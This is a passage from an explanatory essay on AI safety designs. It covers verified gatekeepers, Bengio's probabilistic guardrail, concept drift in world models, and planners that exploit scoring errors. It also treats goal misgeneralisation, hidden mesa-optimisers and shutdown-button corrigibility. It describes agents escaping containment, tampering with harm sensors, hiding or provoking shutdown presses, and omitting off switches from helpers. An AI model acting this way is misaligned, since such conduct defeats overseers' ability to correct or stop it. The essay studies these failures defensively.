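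The agent's motives would stay the same, though. If it wanted to avoid shutdown, it would look for a permitted way to do so, perhaps persuading people not to use the switch. Utility indifference is meant to remove that motive, which a verifier can't do from outside.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to build such a system is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper", which would let powerful AI act only under mathematical safety guarantees. In the original plan, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, some teams would develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs, while others would apply the gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Nine teams began work on applications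 in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November, Dalrymple said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply most of the abilities the £18 million was meant to pay for, so ARIA cancelled that part and put more into the tools. As a first demonstration, he favoured a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

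ARIA later also cancelled the next round of physical applications, and Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. The programme had hoped to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general-purpose chat interface, but by the time of the cancellation ARIA had concluded that companies would release even high-risk models openly. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the new programme thesis published in May, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

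The change makes sense if cyberattacks are the most urgent danger, but the programme will now test only part of the original idea. A verified firewall needs a model of computers and network traffic, so building one won't show whether anyone can model a hospital or an energy market well enough for a guarantee to mean much. Ammann still hopes to reach such domains later.

### Scientist AI and LawZero

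Bengio's Scientist AI is a guardrail without goals that is meant to check agents that have them. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

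The difficulty is that several theories of the world may fit the data and disagree about the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' predictions could drown out that member's warning. Relying on the most pessimistic member would be safe, but some members' theories are barely plausible. The researchers therefore use the most pessimistic prediction among the reasonably plausible theories:

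P(harm | action, true theory, data) ≤ max over plausible theories τ of P(harm | action, τ, data)

To find the plausible theories, the system ranks all theories by their probability given the data. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound then holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the system's prior probability for the true theory.

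Suppose that four theories started out equally likely and that the threshold for blocking an action is 5%.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average prediction is 3.5%, so a guardrail that used it would allow the action. If α is 0.05, the system keeps theories A, B and C, and the bound is 20%, so it blocks the action. But if the four theories start out equally likely, this α guarantees the bound with a probability of just under 80%. Raising that probability to 95% requires an α of about 0.01. The system then also keeps theory D and the bound rises to 90%, so requiring greater confidence makes the guardrail more cautious.

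A simpler bound applies if the observations are independent draws from an unchanging process. With enough data, the system can then use the single theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, though the result doesn't establish how much data is enough. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so the independence assumption is rarely realistic.

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options with unknown rewards for up to 25 turns, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so harm was most likely where rewards were highest. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward, while with α close to 1 it rejected little and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used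 the average prediction.

The game also shows how small risks add up. Even a guardrail that used the true probability of harm allowed many deaths when the threshold was 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

An agent could also try to falsify the data about harm. If a sensor fails to record an accident, the evidence begins to favour the theory "harm is what the sensor records" over "harm is what happens". Until the first such failure, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α the system is likely to keep both. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering if the "harm is what happens" theory counts tampering as harm.

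These results assume that the system can calculate the probabilities exactly and that the true theory is among those it considers. A real guardrail would estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. Even if the predictor has no goals, an agent could still search for actions whose danger the predictor underestimates.

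Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July that LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would judge and block other models. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development. LawZero does not appear to have released a guardrail that outsiders can test.

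### Modelling people and defining harm

The landing has only ten positions and one moving object, but a model of a city would have to cover people, and critics doubt that anyone can write an accurate one. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, which weakens the guarantee instead of making it false. For people, the model can list a range of possible behaviour without assigning probabilities, and the verifier can require a plan to be safe in every case. This works only if the range is limited. No verifier can prove that a self-driving car will never hit a person who might jump in front of it at any moment, so engineers would have to assume that people won't do certain things, and the proof would depend on that assumption.

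Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need to predict the world accurately to carry out a complicated catastrophe. That may be true, but people might still be unable to audit such a model. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

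Harm is also hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well until a capable planner starts looking for plans that satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend starting with narrower properties, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in permitted places. Such guarantees look achievable and useful, but each covers only a danger that someone has already identified.

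Bengio and colleagues propose describing harm in ordinary language and having the AI assign probabilities to the description's possible meanings, so that it doesn't commit to one wrong reading. But automatic translation into formal language is still unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the resulting formulas are usually grammatical but often have the wrong meaning, so a verifier could correctly prove a different property from the one intended. The survey also cites a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

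Even with a good specification, a proof applies only to the model. Suppose the landing is wetter than the designers thought, and the robot slides back on three moves in ten instead of one in ten. Its chance of reaching the stairs rises from 0.14% to about 8%, even though the original proof is still correct. Attackers have also broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

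Dalrymple and colleagues would extend the proofs to hardware and monitor for signs that the model is wrong, so that a backup system can take over. According to the survey, this kind of monitoring is the most mature way of checking language-model agents and the only one in demonstrated commercial use, but its guarantees cover only one step or a short period. Monitoring might not help the robot on the landing in time, because three slides in a row would take it to the stairs.

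### What AI-written proofs change

Formal verification used to be laborious. HACMS, a US defence research programme, showed in the 2010s that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter, but the effort needed for the proofs grew quickly with the size of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues predicted in 2024 that AI could take over much of this work.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines and rule out memory errors for any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found hundreds of bugs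 that earlier testing had missed.

A small program can check every step, so nobody has to read 180 million lines or trust the AI that wrote them. Guaranteed safe AI needs this separation between an untrusted author and a trusted checker. It also makes cheating harder, because a proof has to cover all permitted inputs, while a program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases.

But these proofs were unusually easy to set up. The specifications came from tests that programmers had already written for the libraries, and nearly all programmers agree that a program shouldn't corrupt its memory. The world model described how a processor carries out instructions. There is no comparable specification or world model for an AI that advises patients or runs a company.

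Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude from their work at a verification company that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, so part of ARIA's programme develops ways for people to examine them, for example by bringing up unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

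Easier proofs should also help a little with specification. If checking a draft takes an afternoon instead of a year, engineers can try many drafts and learn from how each one fails. Proofs could also secure the gatekeeper's own software, so that an agent can't break through it. But the 2026 results also make it easier to produce an impressive proof of the wrong property. Overall, they make world-model-plus-verifier schemes much more credible for computer systems, but only slightly more so for AI that deals with people.

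### The five conditions

These schemes give people good access to the objective if the specification is at Level 3 or above, where at least its main rules are written in a formal language. Owners can replace the specification without retraining the planner, but they then need new proofs. The planner's own goals may remain as hard to read as a language model's.

A specification controls behaviour only through a veto, and only if every action must pass the verifier. Within those limits, it controls behaviour more firmly than LeCun's guardrails, which a reactive policy can bypass, or hand-coded drives, which affect plans mostly through learning. But the planner still chooses among the permitted plans, so if the specification omits a danger, nothing else in the scheme steers the planner away from it.

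It is easier to check what the parts of a written world model refer to than the parts of a learned latent state, because a written model can have a variable for the robot's distance from the stairs. Someone still has to connect that variable to the sensors. At Level 4, neural networks make this connection for concepts such as "person", which brings back the errors that affected the learned safety classifiers. How to make the connection for harm or deception is largely unsolved.

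The condition on counterfactuals suits these schemes best, because causal world models are built to predict the effects of actions that nobody takes. Ammann's thesis lists comparisons with doing nothing among the specifications that ARIA's tools should express.

Persistence is also fairly strong, since the specification is stored outside the agent and the agent's learning can't change it. If the agent modifies itself, the verifier can keep checking its plans one at a time, though no general procedure can decide in advance whether every modified agent will be safe. The world model needs more maintenance, because an old proof may become irrelevant if a robot starts using a new kind of wheel or if people change how they behave around robots.

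## What could stop the written objective from governing behaviour?

A readable objective can fail to determine what a system does even if nobody tampers with it. Its terms may refer to the wrong things in the world model, or the planner may find bad plans that it wrongly scores as good. Critics and fast policies may come to pursue a different objective, and one of the learned modules may contain a planner of its own. Researchers have observed most of these failures in small systems, but the case for the hidden planner still rests mainly on argument.

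### Naming a concept in a learned model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered agents whose programmers define the utility function in terms of the things in the agent's world model. One such agent uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its utility function computes from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds to an atom, and the utility function has nothing left to work with. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states that a model recognises.

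An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own sensor readings, which keep their form when the model changes. De Blanc disliked this solution because programmers care about the world, and a reading is a stand-in that the agent might manipulate. He proposed translating the utility function instead:

U_new(s) = Σₛ′ φ(s′ | s) · U_old(s′)

Here φ(s′ | s) is the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to state s′ in the old one. To find φ, a program looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets either model be used in place of the other. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the prediction back and compares it with the prediction made without translating. It also compares the two models' sensor predictions.

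De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched both ends correctly and matched the new middle square about equally to the two old inner squares. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as desired. But if the goal had been the second square from the left, the new second square would have a utility of 1 and the middle square would have a utility of about 0.5 that nobody had specified.

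De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc and said it would be too slow for large models. It also needs an original model that the programmers understand, and a system that learns from scratch never has one. Without one, programmers need some other way to find a concept in the learned model. Byrnes noted that formal proposals for an agent's motives usually skip this step. Most of the older safety proposals have a symbol for "button pressed" but no procedure for finding the button in a learned model.

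Byrnes has sketched a procedure, though he calls it lousy and says it needs much more thought. People would watch online videos and mark the moments that show human flourishing. These labels would be used to train a thought assessor, which would probably respond most strongly to the world model's concept of human flourishing, if it has one.

Engineers can also make chosen concepts easier to find. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) trained a network on a game in which a bird flies between pipes. An extra training term penalised the network when a simple linear formula could not recover the bird's height, speed and angle from its hidden state. Those quantities became easier to read, and so did some that the term didn't include. But this method needs the correct value of each chosen quantity during training, which the game provides for the bird's height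 but which isn't available for human flourishing.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a translation must exist between two agents that make the same predictions about the world but use different internal variables. One agent's concept is certain to be a function of the other's variables if different parts of the world are independent of each other once the concept's value is known, and if that value can be worked out from any one part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, since it can be worked out from any region of the gas and, once it is known, one region gives no further information about another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker conditions give the same guarantee, and that the result still holds with small errors.

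Pain probably does not qualify, because someone who hides it may not show it in their face or voice. An AI that predicts the world much better than people do would also break the assumption of equal predictions. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists, so someone would still have to find it.

### Frozen costs and changing latent states

A term that refers to the right thing today may stop doing so as the world model learns more. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) measured this in small agents that learn a world model and practise inside its predictions. Nijjer taught them one grid-world task, froze the actor, and let the world model learn a second task. In three runs, scores on the first task fell from about 0.96 to 0, 0 and 0.07. The actor's weights hadn't changed, but the latent states it received no longer meant the same thing.

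LeCun's frozen intrinsic cost would be in the same position as this actor. A broken cost could be harder to notice than a broken actor, because the agent would still plan competently, but for the wrong outcome.

Nijjer's agents did not rehearse the first task while learning the second. In longer sequences, the world model kept training on stored experience from every task and drifted less. A frozen readout of the latent states still clearly favoured the right actions on two of the earlier tasks, but not on the hardest one. The reward predictor did better because it kept training along with the world model. At the end, it distinguished success from failure on the hardest task as well as it had when the agent first learned that task.

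This suggests retraining the cost whenever the world model changes, using a protected store of labelled examples. LeCun's cost would then no longer be immutable, and its safety would depend on the examples and on whoever controls them. The alternative is to freeze both the cost and the world model. *Dream to Remember* (2026) does this for robots, using a success classifier that reads the latent states of a frozen world model. The relationship between the classifier and those states can't drift, but when the world model doesn't cover a new task, the robot has to learn that task in the real environment. In Nijjer's one run with a frozen world model, the agent never learned the second task, because it practised only in imagination and its world model could simulate only the first.

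Dividing a world model into modules doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) studied a model with separate experts for different skills and found that the experts all depended on one encoder, which kept changing.

### Plans that exploit the objective

Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans open to an agent is harmful but mistakenly gets the best score. A planner that draws 100 plans at random has a 1% chance of finding such a plan, and one that draws 9,000 has a 59% chance. Because the planner will choose a harmful plan whenever it finds one, more search makes a rare error in the objective, or in the predictions the objective scores, much more likely to determine what the agent does.

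Practical planners search for low-cost plans instead of drawing them at random, which can make the problem worse. The cross-entropy method samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones similar to these, and repeats. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) carried out the planner's current best plan after every round to see whether it worked. In one task, an agent had to get through a door to reach a goal beyond a wall. The plan succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

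The researchers also compared the predicted and true costs of competing plans. At round 10, about 85% of the difference in predicted cost between plans was real. By round 20, 44% was real, so the planner was selecting mostly for the model's mistakes.

In seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had solved in some round. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The world model's predicted cost was little help in detecting these failures, because it was almost as low for plans that failed as for plans that worked. Standard tests for unusual predictions did little better, which makes sense, since the planner had spent 30 rounds making those predictions look good.

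Tian and colleagues traced the problem in the wall task to wrong positions in the training data, though the model's average error had looked normal. They also found a repair that works even if nobody knows about the mistake. A small network estimates the total movement needed to get from each predicted state to the next, and the plan receives a penalty if this estimate doesn't match the planned actions.

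| Wall task, 30 rounds of planning | Final plans that succeed | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 39% | 52% |
| Actions kept within the range of the training data | 52% | 37% |
| Penalty for mismatched movement | 76% | 10% |
| World model retrained on corrected positions | 82% | 5% |

The penalty adds at most about 3% to planning time in the main tests, but it can make results worse. On a pushing task where one planner had lost few problems, it reduced success from 67% to 52%. Replanning can also hide the weakness. The original planner solved 88% of the wall problems when it searched for only 10 rounds and made a second plan if the first one failed. It could recover from missing a door, but a second attempt wouldn't make up for injuring someone.

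*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) describes a planner that requires two measures to agree. The planner compares the predicted latent state with the goal's latent state, and also decodes it into quantities such as positions and compares those. Average success on four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, but the new planner also used a different search method and started from a learned guess, so the gain can't all be attributed to the second measure. Both measures also depend on the same predicted latent state, so they can both be wrong if the world model wrongly predicts that the agent will reach the goal.

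Earlier researchers saw the same pattern in simpler systems. Tian and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Boney and colleagues in which the true reward fell as planning continued while the predicted reward stayed high. They also cite 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on policies that over-optimised a learned reward model.

A small scoring error had this effect in Nijjer's agents. In one task, most episodes ended after about ten steps, but the agents imagined fifteen steps ahead, and the scoring rule kept adding rewards after the imagined episode had ended. The agents then copied the highest-scoring attempts. With a corrected rule, they performed adequately in 95%, 100% and 67% of later tests in the three runs, up from 27%, 19% and 42%.

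A low average error doesn't rule out this kind of failure. As *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out, two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to opposite behaviour. If the right function gives plan A 0.01 and plan B 0, and the learned one gives A 0 and B 0.01, neither score is off by more than 0.01, but an agent that maximises the learned function always picks B, the wrong plan. Multiplying the right function by 1,000 would change the scores far more without changing which plan the agent picks. Engineers therefore need to know whether the objective ranks the plans correctly, especially those near the top.

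A sound verifier is harder to exploit because a planner cannot find a valid proof of something false, no matter how long it searches. However, the planner can still exploit errors in the world model that the proof relies on.

### The wrong goal, competently pursued

A critic or policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward function. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the reward during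 training.

In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, mostly because the coin was in its way. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the critic and the policy had learned different wrong goals. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made this wall permeable, the policy moved the agent through it and further right in all 114 cases. So correcting a critic would not necessarily correct the policy that had learned from it.

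The CoinRun agent had no planner. If LeCun's agent scored predicted states with a written cost for missing the coin, it should go to the coin, as long as its latent state showed where the coin was. In reactive mode, it would be as vulnerable as the CoinRun agent, and it would depend on its critic to estimate costs beyond the planning horizon. Brain-like systems are more vulnerable because learned values determine most of their plans.

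A fast policy can also stop serving an objective that the rest of the system still represents correctly. In Nijjer's longer sequences, the agents' scores on one task fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, although the reward predictor remained accurate. Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the skill using only imagined attempts. Reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but copying the best quarter of the attempts, as scored by the reward predictor and the critic, succeeded in all three. This is encouraging for LeCun's design, in which the policy would learn by copying the planner's results. However, the experiment used small grid worlds, and the agents had lost a skill rather than acquired a new goal.

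Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how goals build up over training. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, most in two stages with a different object in each. Then they offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that were not in its training. For about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had specified.

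Features rewarded in the first stage still attracted the agent after the second, even when they no longer brought reward. If both goals shared a feature, such as being a cross, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about new features. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Programmers who correct a brain-like system's drive halfway through training may therefore not get the agent they would have had by writing the right drive at the start.

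More varied training helps if it separates the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to seek them out everywhere else. But in both cases the researchers already knew what the goal had to be separated from.

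In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues look for a method that doesn't need this knowledge. In their main example, a mouse should find cheese that is nearly always in the corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may leave this behaviour in place. The researchers instead have an adversary choose the mazes with the most regret, which is the gap between the mouse's score and the best possible score. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, these are the mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

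If training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent will provably score within ε of the best possible score in any mix of the available mazes. Current training methods only approximately minimise worst-case regret, and they reduced misgeneralisation compared with ordinary training but didn't eliminate it. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, but a hand-written drive is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations.

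A planner can apply another check while the agent is running. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that set themselves intermediate targets and use a separate evaluator to reject bad ones. The evaluator is also learned, so it needs training on the kinds of bad target it will have to reject.

### Planners inside modules

A mesa-optimiser is a learned network that runs its own search for ways to achieve some goal. The CoinRun agent need not be one, since a habit of running to the right would explain its behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues treat goal misgeneralisation and mesa-optimisation as separate problems. A mesa-optimiser inside LeCun's world model would be especially dangerous because it could predict disaster for every plan except the one that served its own goal. The planner would then choose that plan while following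 the written objective perfectly.

Readers discussed this risk in response to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post about the 2022 design. One argued that training tends to produce planners inside networks because planning is a powerful way to do well. On this view, the other modules in LeCun's agent have less need to develop a planner because the agent already has one. Another reader replied that every module still has a job and could do it better by optimising something.

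The amount of pressure depends on how engineers train each module. If they adjust the world model only to make its predictions more accurate, training will preserve an internal search only where it improves prediction. Such a search might help predict a chess player's next move, for example, but the network would then be modelling the player's goal without adopting it. Byrnes is moderately optimistic that a world model can remain just a world model, because engineers can tailor its structure and training to that one job.

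The post expresses less confidence that the boundaries would hold. If engineers train the modules together to reduce the agent's total cost, the world model or the configurator could begin to learn policies. Training would then favour predictions that lead to low-cost behaviour, even if they were inaccurate. The configurator seems most at risk, because it adjusts all the other modules to help the agent succeed and also sets the guardrails' weights.

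Engineers could reduce the risk by training the world model on prediction alone and blocking any influence from the cost. They could also compare its predictions with what happens, although a module that distorted only a few critical predictions might go undetected. The configurator is harder to isolate because it must learn how its settings affect the agent's performance. Nobody appears to have found a mesa-optimiser in an agent of this type, so the argument that an explicit planner reduces the pressure is plausible but untested.

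### A language model beside an explicit objective

Developers might use a language model as the world model or the planner rather than wait for a capable world model learned from video. They could still keep a separate objective that people write.

Using a language model as the world model would make concepts easier to name. It already has words for pain and shutdown, so designers could write a guardrail in English and ask whether a predicted outcome violates it. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) gives the language model the narrower role of translating sentences into code for an explicit world model. For instance, it defines a new family relation using relations already in the world model. People can read and correct that short definition, but "harm" has no such definition.

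A model can also use the right word and still make the wrong prediction. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that a language model's hidden states can support reasoning without tracking how the outside world changes, which a world model must do. A guardrail against burning people won't help if the model doesn't predict that the pan will tip over.

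Search can exploit a written objective too, because a planner that tries thousands of actions may find one whose predicted outcome only sounds harmless. If the same language model writes the prediction and judges it against the guardrail, a single misunderstanding can affect both steps. Tian and colleagues' fix would be hard to copy here, because very different actions can lead to the same written description.

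When the planner is a language model, misgeneralised goals become the larger worry. The model has been through several stages of training before anyone connects it to the objective, and Brown and Young's work with mazes suggests that preferences from early stages can persist. Having an explicit planner doesn't help, because that planner is the language model, which may already have learned to pursue goals. The written objective can only be used to choose among the plans the model proposes. If every proposal serves some other goal in a way the objective doesn't measure, picking the lowest-cost one won't remove that goal.

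Asking for more proposals gives the system more to choose from, but it also increases the chance that one of them exploits an error in the scoring. Freezing the language model would at least prevent drift. But developers tend to replace these models often, and after each replacement they would have to check that the words in the objective still pick out the same outcomes.

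## Which shutdown and corrigibility proposals could be applied again?

A written objective may fail to govern a system, so people also need a way to stop and correct the system. LeCun's design could use most of the older shutdown and correction proposals, since its planner can compare the same plan with and without a shutdown. A design with a verifier could enforce some of them as rules. The proposals suit brain-like systems least, because most assume an agent that calculates with its utilities. In all three designs, it remains hard to ensure that an agent makes the machines and programs it creates accept shutdown and correction too.

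### The five criteria

Soares and colleagues study corrigibility through a toy problem with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown function, U_S, which favours shutting down safely. They want to combine the two into one function that meets five criteria:

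1. The agent has reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has reason to create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

Soares and colleagues found no function that met all five requirements, and they suspected that the last two conflict. Making a new machine obey takes time away from the agent's normal task, and nobody has said how much time is worth spending. Setting no limit would be a bad answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

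In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designs agents meant to meet all five criteria and a sixth. Holtman also describes a case in which meeting all of them is not enough, so the list is better read as a minimum.

### Utility indifference

Suppose the delivery robot expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses its button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. It can hide the button, which lowers the chance to 10%, or annoy people until the chance rises to 90%. Either action delays the delivery, which reduces its value to 9. The table gives the robot's expected utility for two fixed shutdown payoffs and for Armstrong's method.

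| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | 27.9 |
| Armstrong's correction | 10 | 9 | 9 |

With a payoff of 2 the robot hides the button, and with a payoff of 30 it provokes a press. Armstrong's correction adjusts the payoff to the robot's first action, a. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the combined function is:

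U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first part of f adds the utility the robot would have expected without a press, and the second part subtracts what it expects from U_S. Suppose U_S gives 2 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. If the robot leaves the button alone, it expects 10 without a press, so f is 10 − 2 = 8. After a press, shutting down is worth 2 + 8 = 10 and carrying on is worth 0 + 8 = 8, so the robot shuts down. Before a press, it expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any utility to change the odds of a press.

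The robot therefore behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes both of the faults that Soares and colleagues found. The first fault led to the unsafe construction machines described earlier. Suppose the robot builds a helper, and fitting it with an off switch would lower the robot's utility by 0.1. Without the switch, a press would lead to a disaster that U_S scores at −1,000, but f would then rise to 1,010 and bring the total back to 10. The robot expects 10 without the switch and 9.9 with it, so it leaves the switch out.

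The other fault is that the robot can gain by arranging for its button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose that the robot gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. Since f makes a press worth 10 as well, the robot builds the arm. A robot that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

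Soares and colleagues thought the second fault might be fixed if the robot estimated what it would have received had nobody pressed the button, instead of what it receives when nobody does. They considered the first fault harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They credit another version, in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), with avoiding the first fault, but it still makes agents act on false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

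Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a cruder version of utility indifference, in which the payoff for shutting down equals what the agent expects once it has reached a state where the button matters. The agent can still gain by avoiding those states or by turning itself into an agent without a button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out when utility indifference succeeds. The person must stay vigilant and remain able to shut down the agent and all its subagents, however the agent pursues its task. The agent must treat every instruction as possible, and being careful must not reduce its utility. The first condition assumes much of what a shutdown proposal is meant to ensure.

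Engineers could apply utility indifference to LeCun's design by subtracting the correction term f from the cost and having the planner predict what follows with and without a press of the shutdown button. An error in the critic would have little effect on the balance between the two cases, because the same estimate enters both. The design would fail on persistence, as the helper example shows, and the correction would have no effect in reactive mode. In a brain-like system, f would be a reward for having been shut down, and the agent would have to go through shutdowns to learn from it. f would serve no purpose in a verifier, because a verifier doesn't compare payoffs.

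### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason to resist or value its off switch. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game in which a robot does value the switch. The robot tries to maximise a person's utility, which only the person knows. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

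- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a well-informed person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot would lose by disabling the switch, because the person stops the action when it is bad. This requires the robot to be uncertain and the person to choose well. If the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten, deferring is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 4.6 and is still the best option. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring to the same person is worth 8.45, so the robot acts without asking.

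Later researchers tried to describe the fallible person more carefully. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) gives the person a random utility function. Benavoli and colleagues object that an irrational person in this model tries to minimise their own utility, which is unrealistic, and that the robot never learns what the person wants. In their own model, the robot learns the person's preferences from messages the person sends. They prove that the robot always stays under the supervision of a rational person. If the person is only boundedly rational, the robot has to represent its own uncertainty about what they want, which a standard neural network that outputs one best guess doesn't do.

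Carey's more basic objection is that the robot's initial probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the programmers forgot that the action could do harm, so the robot assigns probability 1 to a value of +10. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that the person is making a mistake. The robot then has no incentive to defer, even though people need the switch most when the programmers have made an error. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on one small module that people have verified, which is also a good argument for having an objective module.

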